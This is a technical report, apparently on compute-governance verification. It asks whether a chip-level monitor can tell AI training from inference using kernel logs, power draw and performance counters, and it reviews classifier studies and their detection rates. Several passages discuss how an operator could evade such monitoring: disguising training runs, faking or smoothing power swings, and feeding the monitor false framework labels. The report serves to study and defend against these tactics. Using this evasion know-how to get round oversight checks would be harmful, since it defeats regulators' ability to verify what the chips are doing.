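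A detector's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. Success is more conclusive, because the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate cannot exceed the distance. Rahman and Tajdari report a detection rate of 98.90% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, which implies a distance of roughly 0.96 or more for the workloads they tested. This result provides little evidence about disguises that nobody has tried.

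To prove that information is missing, a researcher has to produce two different workloads with the same record. The test schedules of Kimpson and colleagues did this for total energy. Each used as much energy as an honest run, so no analysis of the total can distinguish it from that run. But total energy is only a summary. Power readings over time might reveal the timing of training steps, and a log of kernels would contain even more detail. Discarding detail can shrink the distance between two distributions but never increase it, so a fact missing from one reading may still be available elsewhere on the chip.

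With unlimited computing power, an observer could in principle recover an encrypted message from the encrypted numbers and the accompanying public keys. The distance between two sets of encrypted records can therefore be large even though no practical program can tell them apart. The bound rules out some detectors, but it does not guarantee that anyone can build the others.

Some facts about a workload are not on the chip in any form, so a governor can get them only from outside. One is the purpose of the software-vulnerability search that Petrie and colleagues describe. Another is what happens to generated text after it leaves the chip, which determines whether the chip was serving customers or contributing to reinforcement learning. The total size of a training run can also be missing from the chip when the chip performs only a small share of the run.

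## From kernels to models: the semantic gap

A governor with a complete log of the kernels on its chip might still be unable to apply a rule to it, because the log records kernels, addresses and bytes, while the rule is about models, training and runs. Computer scientists call this kind of mismatch between two levels of description a semantic gap. The log may well contain the facts the governor needs, but the governor can use them only if its designers know how software turns a model into kernels.

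### Monitoring virtual machines

The term "semantic gap" comes from research on virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A smaller program beneath it, the hypervisor, divides the real hardware among several virtual machines. In 2001, computer scientists proposed moving security services from the operating system into the hypervisor, so that an intruder who took over the operating system could not switch them off. They called the drawback of this design the semantic gap. A service below the operating system can read every block on a disk, but it can't check whether a file is intact unless it knows how the operating system arranges files there.

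Two years later, Garfinkel and Rosenblum's *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* presented a working monitor of this kind. The monitor had direct access only to hardware state, such as memory pages and registers, and to hardware events, such as interrupts. To translate these into information about programs and files, Garfinkel and Rosenblum built knowledge of the operating system's data structures into the monitor. Bauman, Ayoade and Lin's *A Survey on Hypervisor-Based Monitoring* (2015) describes the hypervisor's view as complete but made up of "just ones and zeros with no context".

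Even to list the running programs, the hypervisor has to find the operating system's records of them in memory and know which bytes of each record hold the program's name, owner and priority. *SoK*, a 2014 review of the field by Jain, Baig and colleagues, cites a count of 29,488 data structures of 231 types at the core of one running Linux system. A new version of Linux appears every two or three months and may change the layout of any of them, so tools that experts write by hand soon go out of date. Most later tools work out the layout automatically, from the source code or by observing a clean copy of the system.

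*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) defines the semantic gap as the hypervisor's inability to reconstruct what a memory access means inside the virtual machine. A governor has the same difficulty with an accelerator. Developers write AI models in a framework, a software library such as PyTorch, but the governor sits below it and receives only the commands the framework produces.

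### One kernel, three possible roles

A single layer of a model is enough to show the problem. In the forward pass, the layer multiplies its input by its weights:

Y = XW

X has one row for each token, and W holds the weights. During training, the backward pass reaches this layer with dY, the gradient of the error with respect to Y, and computes two more products:

dX = dY·Wᵀ

dW = Xᵀ·dY

The ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped. The preceding layer uses dX to continue the backward pass, and the optimizer uses dW to update the weights.

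If the batch contains 8,192 tokens and W is 8,192 by 8,192, all six matrices have the same shape and take up 134 megabytes each at two bytes per number. Each of the three multiplications takes 2 × 8,192³, or about 1.1 × 10^12, FLOP, which an H100 at full speed would finish in 1.1 milliseconds. A governor can't determine which of the three a kernel is from its size, FLOP count and duration. The first also occurs in inference, while the other two ordinarily occur only in training.

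Real layers are rarely this symmetrical. With T tokens and a weight matrix of D rows and F columns, each product still takes 2 × T × D × F operations, but the shapes differ. The third product always has the shape of the weight matrix, however many tokens are in the batch, so a log of dimensions narrows down which product ran. The command that launches a multiplication may also mark an input as transposed, but this is a weaker clue because PyTorch stores its weight matrices in transposed form, so even its forward pass multiplies by a transpose.

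The role becomes clear from what happens before and after the kernel.

| Product | Where the inputs come from | What uses the result |
|---|---|---|
| Y = XW | The preceding layer and the stored weights | The next layer |
| dX = dY·Wᵀ | The next layer's backward pass and the stored weights | The preceding layer's backward pass |
| dW = Xᵀ·dY | The saved input of the forward pass and the next layer's backward pass | The optimizer, which changes W |

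One clue to whether the chip is running training or inference is how long it keeps a layer's input. In inference, the software can usually overwrite the input soon after the layer has used it, but in training it has to keep the input until the backward pass returns to that layer, or compute it again.

Writes to the weights are stronger evidence of training. Inference reads W without changing it. In training, a later kernel reads the gradient dW and writes new values to the addresses that hold W. Weights also change when someone loads another model, so a write alone doesn't establish training. The governor has to trace the new values back to dW.

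The order of the operations is a third clue. In a model with three layers, two rounds of inference read the weights in the order W₁, W₂, W₃, W₁, W₂, W₃, while a training step reads them forwards and then backwards, in the order W₁, W₂, W₃, W₃, W₂, W₁.

To use any of these clues, the governor has to keep track of buffers, the blocks of memory that each hold one matrix. Software constantly reuses the same addresses for new data, so the governor must record when each buffer's contents change. Programs that analyse models already do similar bookkeeping. *DFIT* (Alam, Hossain and Ahmed, 2026) uses a tool of about 200 lines to follow every intermediate value in a compiled model from the operation that produces it to the last one that reads it. The paper uses this to work out how much memory fifteen models need on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator with 8 megabytes of on-chip memory. The compiler's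 report, which counts only weights, suggested that all fifteen would fit, but six did not once the tool included intermediate values. However, *DFIT* works from the compiler's description of each model, which a governor would have to recover from the chip's activity.

### What the compiler changes

A compiler translates a model's layers into kernels and optimizes them for speed. It fuses small operations into one kernel so that the chip doesn't have to write every intermediate result to memory and read it back. It splits large operations into several kernels, and it may reorder operations that don't depend on each other. The resulting kernels can look very different from the layers the developer wrote.

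Chu and Li (2026) explain in *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* that PyTorch's compiler sends most matrix multiplications to ready-made kernels from libraries such as Nvidia's. It fuses smaller operations, such as additions and normalisations, into new kernels that it generates for the model being compiled. One such kernel can perform several operations that never run separately.

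The same network can therefore produce very different logs. Chu and Li compiled an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. The compiler turned it into 1,280 small matrix multiplications, each followed by another kernel that combined partial results. When they used Nvidia's specialised library instead, it combined part of the work for all 128 steps of the sequence into one large multiplication, and the 1,280 follow-up kernels disappeared. The running time fell from 14.5 to 4.0 milliseconds. They also sped up GPT-2, an early language model, partly by switching to 16-bit numbers. That switch added 288 kernels that only convert numbers between formats, although the total time fell from 7.3 to 4.2 milliseconds. A governor that identified models by counting kernels would have treated the two versions of each network as different workloads.

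The choice of kernel can change even when the model and its software stay the same. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) measured language model inference on an H100. When the chip processed a full prompt, Nvidia's library used a kernel for one type of layer that kept the arithmetic units about 97% busy. When most of the prompt was already cached from an earlier request, the library used a different kernel for the same layer, and utilization fell to about 9%.

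Training adds many operations that the developer never wrote. Alam and colleagues compiled a vision transformer, a model for processing images, for training on a Cerebras chip. The compiled model contained 10,262 operations, such as a single multiplication or addition of whole matrices. Only 1,003 belonged to the forward pass. The backward pass accounted for 1,506, the optimizer for 6,330 and the calculation of performance metrics for 1,423. The same model had 810 operations when compiled for inference. These totals don't measure the amount of computation, because one large multiplication can take far more work than thousands of small optimizer operations.

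### Labels from the framework

Engineers who want to speed up a model need to know which layer each kernel belongs to. They cannot get this from the chip alone, so their tools add information from the framework.

*XSP* (Li, Dakkak and colleagues, 2019) uses the image classifier ResNet-50 as its example. Existing tools could identify the slowest layer, the 208th, and the slowest kernel, but they could not show whether that kernel belonged to that layer. Nvidia's solution was to add markers to the framework before and after each layer. These markers could prevent the compiler from fusing neighbouring layers, so the marked program could differ from the one the engineer wanted to study.

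Li and colleagues avoided the markers by combining two timelines. The framework's profiler recorded when each layer started and ended, and Nvidia's tools recorded when the software launched each kernel. If a launch fell within a layer's interval, they assigned the kernel to that layer. When intervals overlapped, they ran the model again with one operation at a time. Timing the layers added 157 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 275 milliseconds.

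Zhu, Phanishayee and Pekhimenko (2020) did something similar for training in *Daydream*. Nvidia's tracing tool gave them the name, start time and duration of every kernel, but no information about the application. They modified three frameworks to record a timestamp for each layer, then used the link between each launch command and its kernel to label the kernel with its layer. They also found that training was highly sequential. Only one or two threads on the main processor controlled the work, and few kernels ran at the same time. This would help a governor, because the order of the kernels in its log would largely match the order of the calculation.

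Kernel names are a poor substitute for such labels. Chu and Li point out that a model with twelve identical layers launches the same multiplication under the same name in each layer. A name is also only text that a programmer or compiler chose. When Chu and Li added labels from PyTorch, they could match 95% to 100% of the kernel running time in two compiled workloads to specific operations. More than 85% of the LSTM's kernel running time remained unmatched, because Nvidia's closed library attaches no labels to its internal kernels. They tested three workloads on a single GPU and measured only forward passes.

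PyTorch now includes part of this function. Its *TorchInductor and AOTInductor Provenance Tracking* (2025) describes a setting that makes the compiler record which of the developer's operations went into each kernel and number repeated calls to the same kernel so that engineers can tell them apart.

The most complete mapping comes from Alam and colleagues. They used the Cerebras compiler's records to examine 152,682 operations in seven families of models, and traced between 99.69% and 99.96% of them to a particular part of the model, including all operations in the backward pass and the optimizer. But only 998 of the vision transformer's 10,262 training operations corresponded to a line of the developer's model code, because the compiler had generated the rest. Their tool increased running time by 3.5% to 13.6% across three types of accelerator, depending on the level of detail. No vendor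 publishes a correct mapping to compare against, so Alam and colleagues could not check whether the compiler's records were right. They could not trace operations to source code on the Edge TPU, whose compiler keeps no such records.

### Reconstruction without labels

Attackers have recovered whole models without help from the framework. In *Hermes Attack* (2020), researchers intercepted unencrypted PCIe traffic between a server's main processor and its GPU, and rebuilt each model's architecture, settings and weights in 5 to 17 minutes. The copies had exactly the same accuracy as the originals on 10,000 test images.

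For a governor, this is encouraging evidence that ordinary traffic can contain a full description of a model and that software can decode it. But the attackers had some advantages, because they were copying finished models, whose weights cross the connection when the software loads them, and the owners had no reason to make the traffic misleading. A governor classifying training would have to interpret weights that change on the chip and may not leave it for hours.

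Nvidia's confidential computing mode would defeat the attack, but it would not necessarily stop a governor from doing the same analysis if the governor has access to the decrypted commands, as Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processor would.

### When the software is not on the verifier's side

Jain and colleagues divide the semantic gap into two problems. The weak semantic gap is the engineering task of translating memory contents into facts about an operating system that behaves as expected, which they consider solved. The strong semantic gap is the same task when the operating system is designed to mislead the monitor, which they consider an open security problem. For example, a monitor may list running programs by reading the operating system's own list, but a compromised operating system can leave programs off it. Jain and colleagues found that all existing solutions assumed the operating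 system could be trusted, even though monitors were usually built because it could not.

For two decades, monitoring tools relied on a trusted hypervisor that could access everything inside the virtual machine. *RealmEye* (2026) explains that this approach doesn't work for confidential virtual machines, because they don't assume such a hypervisor.

The mapping tools for accelerators have made good progress on the weak version of the problem, in which the software cooperates. In that case, a label such as "optimizer" would nearly settle whether a chip is training. But under a treaty, the data centre's operator controls the framework that writes the label, so the governor has to solve the strong version, which the profiling studies did not test.

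Jain and colleagues suggest borrowing an idea from the InkTag system. When an application sends the operating system a request to load a file into memory, it also sends the request to the hypervisor. The operating system must then identify which request each change in memory serves, and the hypervisor checks this against the actual contents. The hypervisor therefore only has to verify the untrusted operating system's interpretation, which is easier than interpreting memory itself.

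A governor could treat labels in the same way. If the framework labels a kernel as part of an inference job, the kernel's output should not end up in an update to the model's weights. If the kernel is labeled as multiplying two particular matrices, the governor could test the output with a random vector, as in the challenges of Monfared and colleagues. False labels would then have to agree with the data that the chip processed. InkTag trusts the application that makes the request, but a governor can't, because an operator under a treaty may control every program on the server.

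### Rice's theorem

A more fundamental objection comes from the theory of computation. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of the function that a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. If "trains a model" is such a property, a perfect governor may seem mathematically impossible.

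No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever train a model. To see why, take a program P that does no training and add a small training job to the end. The combined program trains a model if and only if P finishes, so an algorithm that could always detect training could also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

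However, the construction depends on predicting what a program will do, and a governor can wait to see what it does. As long as P is running, the verdict "no training so far" is correct, and if P finishes and the training job starts, the evidence appears in the log. Whether a chip used certain gradients to change certain weights between noon and one o'clock is a question about a finite list of events. At 5,000 kernel launches a second, a full day's log has 432 million entries, which a program can read from start to finish.

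The theorem is more relevant if the governor has to approve programs before they run. It doesn't strictly apply to real accelerators, because their memory is finite, but an H100's 640 billion bits of memory have 2 to the power of 640 billion possible states, far too many to examine. The theorem only rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program, so a governor can avoid the problem by refusing programs it can't analyse or by accepting only programs from an approved list. A rule can also require operators to use programs that are easy to check.

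Two obstacles remain that are unrelated to Rice's theorem. First, permitted and forbidden work can leave the same record. Second, training, as usually defined, has to improve the model. A log can show that weights changed and how the chip calculated the change, but to find out whether the model improved, someone has to test it or infer the improvement from the method.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

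Nvidia has already sold a chip that recognised one kind of workload and restricted it on the owner's machine. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying many of the graphics cards Nvidia had intended for video games. In February, the company released the RTX 3060, a card whose driver looked for specific attributes of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about half. The driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another to make the limiter harder for owners to remove, but miners eventually overcame it.

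The limiter's classification problem was much easier than a governor's would be. Ethereum's mining algorithm was public and fixed. For each attempt, a miner had to read 64 blocks of 128 bytes from unpredictable positions in a dataset of several gigabytes and combine them according to a set formula. If a miner changed the formula, the rest of the network rejected the answer and the miner earned nothing. Nvidia could therefore study one algorithm in advance, knowing that every Ethereum miner would compute the same function.

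Training has no such formula. Developers choose the architecture, optimizer, number format and batch size, and they keep inventing new methods because better ones save money. No outside network rejects a model for having an unusual training procedure. Running an unpublished optimizer still counts as training if the model improves, but a detector that matches known kernels might have no entry for it. The buffer clues are more general because they depend on how weights change rather than on particular kernels, but they still work only if training has a recognisable structure of gradients and updates. An approved list of training and inference programs would bring the governor's task closer to Nvidia's, but developers would have to wait for approval whenever they wanted to try something new.

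## What separates training from inference on one chip

An ordinary training step takes about three times as many operations as inference on the same text, keeps about eight times as much model data in memory, and ends by rewriting the weights. A governor that can follow individual buffers can look for the rewriting directly, but one with only sensor readings or performance counters has to rely on side effects such as memory use and power draw. Inference can produce many of the same effects.

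### Operations per token

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) gives the usual estimate of compute per token. A forward pass through a model with N weights takes about 2N FLOP per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as much, because it computes two matrix products per layer instead of one, so training takes about 6N FLOP per token.

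A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 billion FLOP per token for inference and 48 billion for training. At full speed, an H100 could process about 62,000 input tokens a second when running this model, or about 21,000 tokens a second when training it.

Both numbers leave out part of the compute for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the text. Kaplan and colleagues give this part as 2 × layers × context length × width. It was small in their experiments, which used 1,024-token contexts, but by their formula it reaches 2N when the context is 12 times as long as the model is wide. For a model with a width of 4,096, that happens at about 49,000 tokens. At twice that length, the forward pass alone takes 6N per token, so reading a very long document can take as much compute per token as training on short ones.

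The amount of compute training needs varies too. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and compute them again when the backward pass needs them, which raises the total to about 8N. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of fine-tuning, lowers the total by freezing the model and training a small set of added weights, so the chip can skip the weight gradients for the frozen part. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of full fine-tuning's, or roughly 4N.

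An operation count alone can't distinguish training from inference. For example, 48 billion FLOP could be one token of training or three tokens of inference on the same model. To use the ratio, a governor needs the model's size and the number of tokens. It could work these out from the matrix dimensions in a kernel log, but not from power or utilisation readings.

### Model data in memory

For inference at 16-bit precision, the chip stores two bytes per weight. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) lists what ordinary training adds, assuming the Adam optimizer and mixed-precision training. Adam adjusts the correction for each weight using two running averages. Mixed-precision training does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits but keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small corrections aren't lost to rounding.

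| Stored data | Bytes per weight | Model with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights (all that inference needs) | 2 | 16 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 16 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's average of past gradients | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's average of past squared gradients | 4 | 32 GB |
| Total for training | 16 | 128 GB |

Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results saved for the backward pass. For a model with 1.5 billion weights and a batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that activations take about 60 GB, or about 8 GB if the chip recomputes most of them.

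An H100 has 80 GB of memory, which is ample for running the 8-billion-weight model but not enough to train it in the ordinary way on that chip alone. Inference can also fill a chip's memory, because the chip keeps a cache of intermediate results for every earlier token in each conversation. By the formula in *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Kundu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 needs about half a megabyte per token. On an H200, which has 141 GB, the caches of 26 conversations of 8,192 tokens each would fill the 112 GB difference between inference and training. Many newer models store less per token, but their operators can then serve more users at once.

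Training can also need far less than 16 bytes per weight. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) calls that figure an accounting convention, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) reviews optimizers designed to store less than Adam. Kaplan and colleagues switched to one of these for their largest models because they ran short of memory. Sharding reduces the amount on each chip much further. In Rajbhandari and colleagues' example, training a model with 7.5 billion weights takes 120 GB on one chip, but 1.9 GB per chip when the model data is split across 64 chips. A chip in that group could hold less model data than one running the same model for customers.

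LoRA removes most of the difference in memory use. It adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to each weight matrix it adapts, and trains only B and A. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so they contain 65,536 weights in total, or 0.4% as many. Only the thin matrices need gradients and optimizer data. If they make up 0.4% of the 8-billion-weight model, training takes about 16.5 GB before activations, compared with 16 GB for inference.

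Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found the same effect at a larger scale. LoRA reduced the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, the size of the 16-bit weights alone. The large memory footprint therefore comes from training all the weights with Adam, and training in general doesn't require it.

### Arithmetic intensity

Performance counters offer another possible clue, the balance between calculation and memory traffic. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a kernel performs for each byte it moves to or from the chip's memory. In the roofline model, a standard way to estimate a kernel's maximum speed,

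speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (intensity × memory bandwidth).

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte. A kernel that performs fewer operations per byte is memory-bound, meaning the arithmetic units are idle part of the time until data arrives, while one that performs more is compute-bound.

The intensity of a matrix multiplication depends mainly on how many tokens the chip processes together. If T tokens pass through a layer with D rows and D columns, the chip performs 2TD² operations. At two bytes per number, it moves 2D² bytes of weights and 4TD bytes of inputs and outputs, so the intensity is

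TD / (2T + D).

The table applies this to a layer of width 8,192. The optimizer row instead assumes about 15 operations and 28 bytes of traffic per weight.

| Work | Operations per byte | Limit on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam update | about 0.5 | Memory |
| Generating a token for one user | about 1 | Memory |
| Processing a prompt of 200 tokens | about 190 | Memory |
| Processing 8,192 prompt tokens together | about 2,700 | Arithmetic |
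| Forward or backward pass on 8,192 training tokens | about 2,700 | Arithmetic |

Language model inference has two phases. In the first, often called prefill, the chip processes the entire prompt at once, which is usually compute-heavy. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Decode is memory-bound because the chip has to read all the weights again for each token. Serving many users together increases the computation per byte read in decode, since one read of the weights then produces a token for each user.

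Whether inference is limited by arithmetic or by memory bandwidth also depends on the chip. Kundu and colleagues calculated how a model with 13 billion weights would process a 200-token prompt. Compute-bound multiplications took up about 67% of the matrix multiplication time on an A100 but none of it on an H100, because arithmetic speed increased more than memory bandwidth between the two chips. With 16 prompts processed together, the shares were 96% on the A100 and 85% on the H100.

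Rahman and Tajdari tested whether intensity could identify training. They measured 286 non-training configurations on an H100 NVL (an H100 with 94 GB of memory), and 101 of them (35.3%) fell within the range of intensities they had found for training. Prompt processing with GPT-2 models at 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly. Decode stayed memory-bound. Image classifiers entered the training range at larger batch sizes, and some newer image models did so with a single image.

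Rahman and Tajdari chose the configurations to probe difficult cases, and most were small models by current standards, so the 35.3% is not an estimate of how often a data centre would get a false alarm. The overlap isn't surprising, though, because processing a prompt and the forward pass of a training step are nearly the same calculation. A snapshot can also miss a training job, which would look memory-bound if a governor took its reading during the optimizer update.

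Ordinary monitoring software has the same limitation. Harvard's Kempner Institute has a dashboard, KempnerPulse, that sorts GPUs into 12 categories by their current counter readings. None of the categories is specific to training or to inference. The dashboard labels a GPU "tensor-heavy compute" if its specialised matrix circuits are active at least 50% of the time and its compute units at least 60%. The institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* explains this label as "DL [deep learning] training or large-scale inference at peak tensor throughput". The dashboard is meant to help users find bottlenecks, and the distinction hardly matters for that.

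### Patterns over time

A longer record shows the order of different kinds of work. An ordinary training job repeats a cycle of compute-heavy forward and backward passes followed by a memory-bound optimizer update. In an example from *Chronicals* (2026), which describes software for faster fine-tuning, memory traffic makes the update take at least 6.9 milliseconds, about 70 times as long as its arithmetic would need.

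At 28 bytes per weight, updating the 8-billion-weight model moves 224 GB. Two H100s sharing the work would need at least 33 milliseconds, and 64 of them about 1 millisecond. The forward and backward passes take much longer, about 0.8 seconds at full speed if each chip processes 16,384 tokens.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the weight update stood out most in the current an H200 drew during training, appearing as a brief, deep dip in power. Most of the useful signal in their recordings of AI work lay below 20,000 cycles per second, which is slow for an electronic probe but far too fast for a sensor that takes one reading a second. Every training recording in their main dataset contained at least one complete update, but developers often process several batches before each update, so a short recording could miss it. LoRA updates also leave a shorter trace because they change so few weights.

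When many chips train together, they also pause to exchange gradients. According to *EasyRider* (2026), these pauses can cut an H100's power draw by 80% within milliseconds. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) reports that the compute-heavy part typically fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that each cycle lasts about a second. A sensor has to take more than two readings per second to measure a one-second cycle correctly, so the once-a-second readings that Rahman and Tajdari used can capture only slower patterns or a distorted version of this one.

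These pauses come from how developers currently coordinate chips, so they are weaker evidence than the update. Scher and Thiergart think an operator could probably fake or hide the resulting power swings with little loss of performance. Data centres also have an innocent reason to smooth the swings, because sudden ones can destabilise the electricity grid. *EasyRider* describes a power supply that spreads each change over thirty seconds or more. A meter outside the rack would then record a gradual change, but a sensor on the chip would still register the drop.

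During inference, a chip's load depends on how people use the model. The chip processes each prompt in a short burst, called prefill, then generates the answer over a longer period, called decode. In an *AIMeter* (2025) test of a 7-billion-parameter model on an A800 GPU, prefill drew nearly 90 watts more at its peak than decode. With many users, these bursts come at irregular times. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) describes some serving systems that run both phases on one chip and others that run them on separate chips. A chip that runs only prefill can have a steady, compute-heavy load. The load can also be steady when a company runs a model over a large archive of documents, since no users are waiting for answers.

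Inference can also have a regular rhythm. Image generators usually start from random noise and remove it in a fixed number of steps. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) recorded one on an H100 reaching the chip's power limit 25 times per batch, once per step, so regular peaks don't establish that a chip is training. The weight update is more specific to training, which has to change the weights somewhere, but the chip that computes the gradients may not be the one that applies them.

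### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari compare training and inference on the same number of tokens when they argue that training can't avoid using extra energy. Suppose two H100s run the 8-billion-weight model all day at the same high power, one reading 62,000 tokens a second and the other training on 21,000. Both use about the same energy. Training's extra energy per token shows up as fewer tokens processed, and a governor with only a power sensor can't count tokens.

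Even with a count, the factor of three applies only if the chip processes text the same way in training and inference, which it does not when generating text. To generate one token for one user, an H100 must read all 16 GB of weights, which takes about 5 milliseconds. In that time it could train on about 100 tokens at full speed. Even if generation draws only half as much power as training, and training reaches only 40% of full speed, generating one token uses as much energy as training on about 20. If 64 users share each read of the weights, the energy per generated token falls to about a third of that per training token, ignoring the memory traffic for the users' caches.

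Measurements confirm that the energy inference uses per token varies. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) fitted a value of 1.72 joules per generated token in one setup and found that processing the prompt added very little. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), which tested H100s and H200s, found that larger batches and longer answers can reduce the energy per token. Kimpson and colleagues explain that the energy per operation also varies with the number format and the values in the calculation.

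Rahman and Tajdari also cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres in which inference drew less power than training. This is useful statistical evidence, but the backward pass is probably not the main reason for the difference. A chip that does three times as much work per token can take three times as long instead of drawing more power. A more likely explanation is that decode leaves the arithmetic units partly idle. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* found that language models generally drew much less than the chip's maximum power for this reason. A chip that only processes prompts, or that generates images, may not show the same difference.

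Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relies less on the energy argument than their discussion suggests. The first of its two stages separates AI from other work using absolute levels of power and memory. The second separates training from inference using the shape and timing of the readings. Rahman and Tajdari removed the absolute levels from this stage so that the classifier would not depend on particular models or chips.

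A governor with a kernel log could look directly for the backward pass and the weight update. It could also count the tokens and compare the count with the energy used, but that would mainly serve to check whether the log was complete.

The amount of compute training requires is more useful for setting an upper limit on how much training a chip could have done. At 6N FLOP per token, one H100 using 16-bit arithmetic can train all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model on at most about 1.8 billion tokens a day. If its power readings show that it was idle for half the day, the limit falls to about 0.9 billion.

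## How accurately single-chip measurements pick out training

In laboratory tests from 2026, classifiers using only power draw and other sensor readings from one chip correctly distinguished training from other work about 97% to 98% of the time. That is a strong result given how closely some inference resembles training, but the classifiers would be less useful to a regulator than these figures suggest. Most of the chips a regulator checked would not be training, so even a low false alarm rate would produce many false alarms. An operator trying to hide training would also look for cases that the classifier gets wrong.

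### Readings once a second

Rahman and Tajdari made the largest set of recordings. They took their nine sensor readings on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip with 6 GB of memory to the B200, a data-centre chip with 192 GB. Of the 1,404 runs, which used about 117 GPU-hours in total, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as physics simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. In 421 of the training runs, they attempted to disguise the work as something else. The largest models they trained had 70 billion weights, and the largest servers they used had eight chips.

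They cut each recording into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each window, such as the average power, the variation in memory use and the strength of any repeating pattern. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, then classified each window. Each of its 400 trees uses a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether average power exceeds a certain level, to decide its vote. The trees learn these questions from labelled examples. Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups and tested each group on a forest that had learned from the other four, so no forest was tested on runs it had learned from.

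With these windows, the forest was 98.21% accurate, with a detection rate of 98.90% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up the features with fixed weights, was only 89.81% accurate, which suggests that much of the evidence lies in combinations of readings. The power readings seem accurate. Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's own sensor with a wall-socket meter on a desktop computer and found that, for ordinary workloads, each extra watt on the sensor matched 0.97 watts at the socket.

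In a stricter test using only undisguised work, Rahman and Tajdari withheld every run of one workload at a time when fitting the forest. Accuracy on the withheld workload averaged 97.6%, compared with a reported 100% on new runs of familiar, undisguised workloads. The 100% is hard to reconcile with the main test's false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Every disguised run was training, so all the false alarms must have come from undisguised work. A plausible explanation is that the forest in the main test had also learned from disguised training, which made it more likely to mistake undisguised inference for training.

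After learning from eight GPU models, the forest classified runs on the ninth with at least 99.4% accuracy, whichever model was left out. Results were less reliable when it learned from only one model. A forest that learned from one data-centre chip stayed above 90% on other data-centre chips, but one that learned from a consumer card often fell below 50% on data-centre chips. A verifier would therefore need recordings from a good range of chips, though not from every type it might encounter. Because the same workloads ran on several GPU models, these tests are better evidence about new chips than about new kinds of work.

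### Ten million readings a second

Gargiulo and Kulp used a single, much faster measurement. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second, in five-second traces.

The 930 traces covered 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle chip. For each model, Gargiulo and Kulp made ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three forms of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and a version that processes several batches before each weight update. They also used random forests, one to separate AI from other work and a second to separate training from inference. The 30 features described the rhythm and frequencies of the current but not its absolute strength.

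On models left out of the forests' training data, the three-way classification was correct 97% of the time. Always answering "training" would have scored 55%, since 510 of the 930 traces came from training. The clearest sign of training was the dip in current during the optimizer update. The phases of a training step differed most below 200 Hz.

When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second, accuracy was still about 95%. That rate is slow enough for much cheaper equipment. They did not test anything close to the once-a-second readings of a chip's own sensors, so it remains unclear how far the rate could fall before the update could no longer be detected.

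In one way this was a harder test than Rahman and Tajdari's. For each model, the inference job read batches of text of the same length and number as in ordinary training, so the two jobs differed only in the backward pass and the update. A classifier could not rely on inference using less text. But none of the inference recordings included generating text, which takes up most of a chatbot's working time, so the 97% does not directly measure accuracy on a chip that is writing answers.

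### Different kinds of training

Both studies gave their classifiers examples of training and of other work, but *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested a classifier that learned only from examples of training. These all came from Llama, a family of language models that learn to predict the next word. The classifier measured how much the pattern of power use in each new recording differed from those examples.

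Training runs of Qwen, another family of models that predict the next word, were close to the Llama runs. Inference runs and training runs of ResNet-50, an image classifier, were further away. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in hidden words, was near the boundary between accepted and rejected runs.

The classifier had evidently learned to recognise Llama-like training, and other training resembled it to varying degrees. That might suit a rule about large language models. It would work less well for a rule that covers all training, because the classifier would treat image-model training much like inference and could classify a new way of training language models either way. Adding examples of other kinds of training would help with the kinds the verifier already knows about. The study used a single GPU under controlled conditions, so it gives little idea of how much ordinary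 variation in a data centre would obscure these differences.

### Detection rates under disguise

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each round they devised new disguises and then retrained the classifier on the results. After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected every further run that used that disguise.

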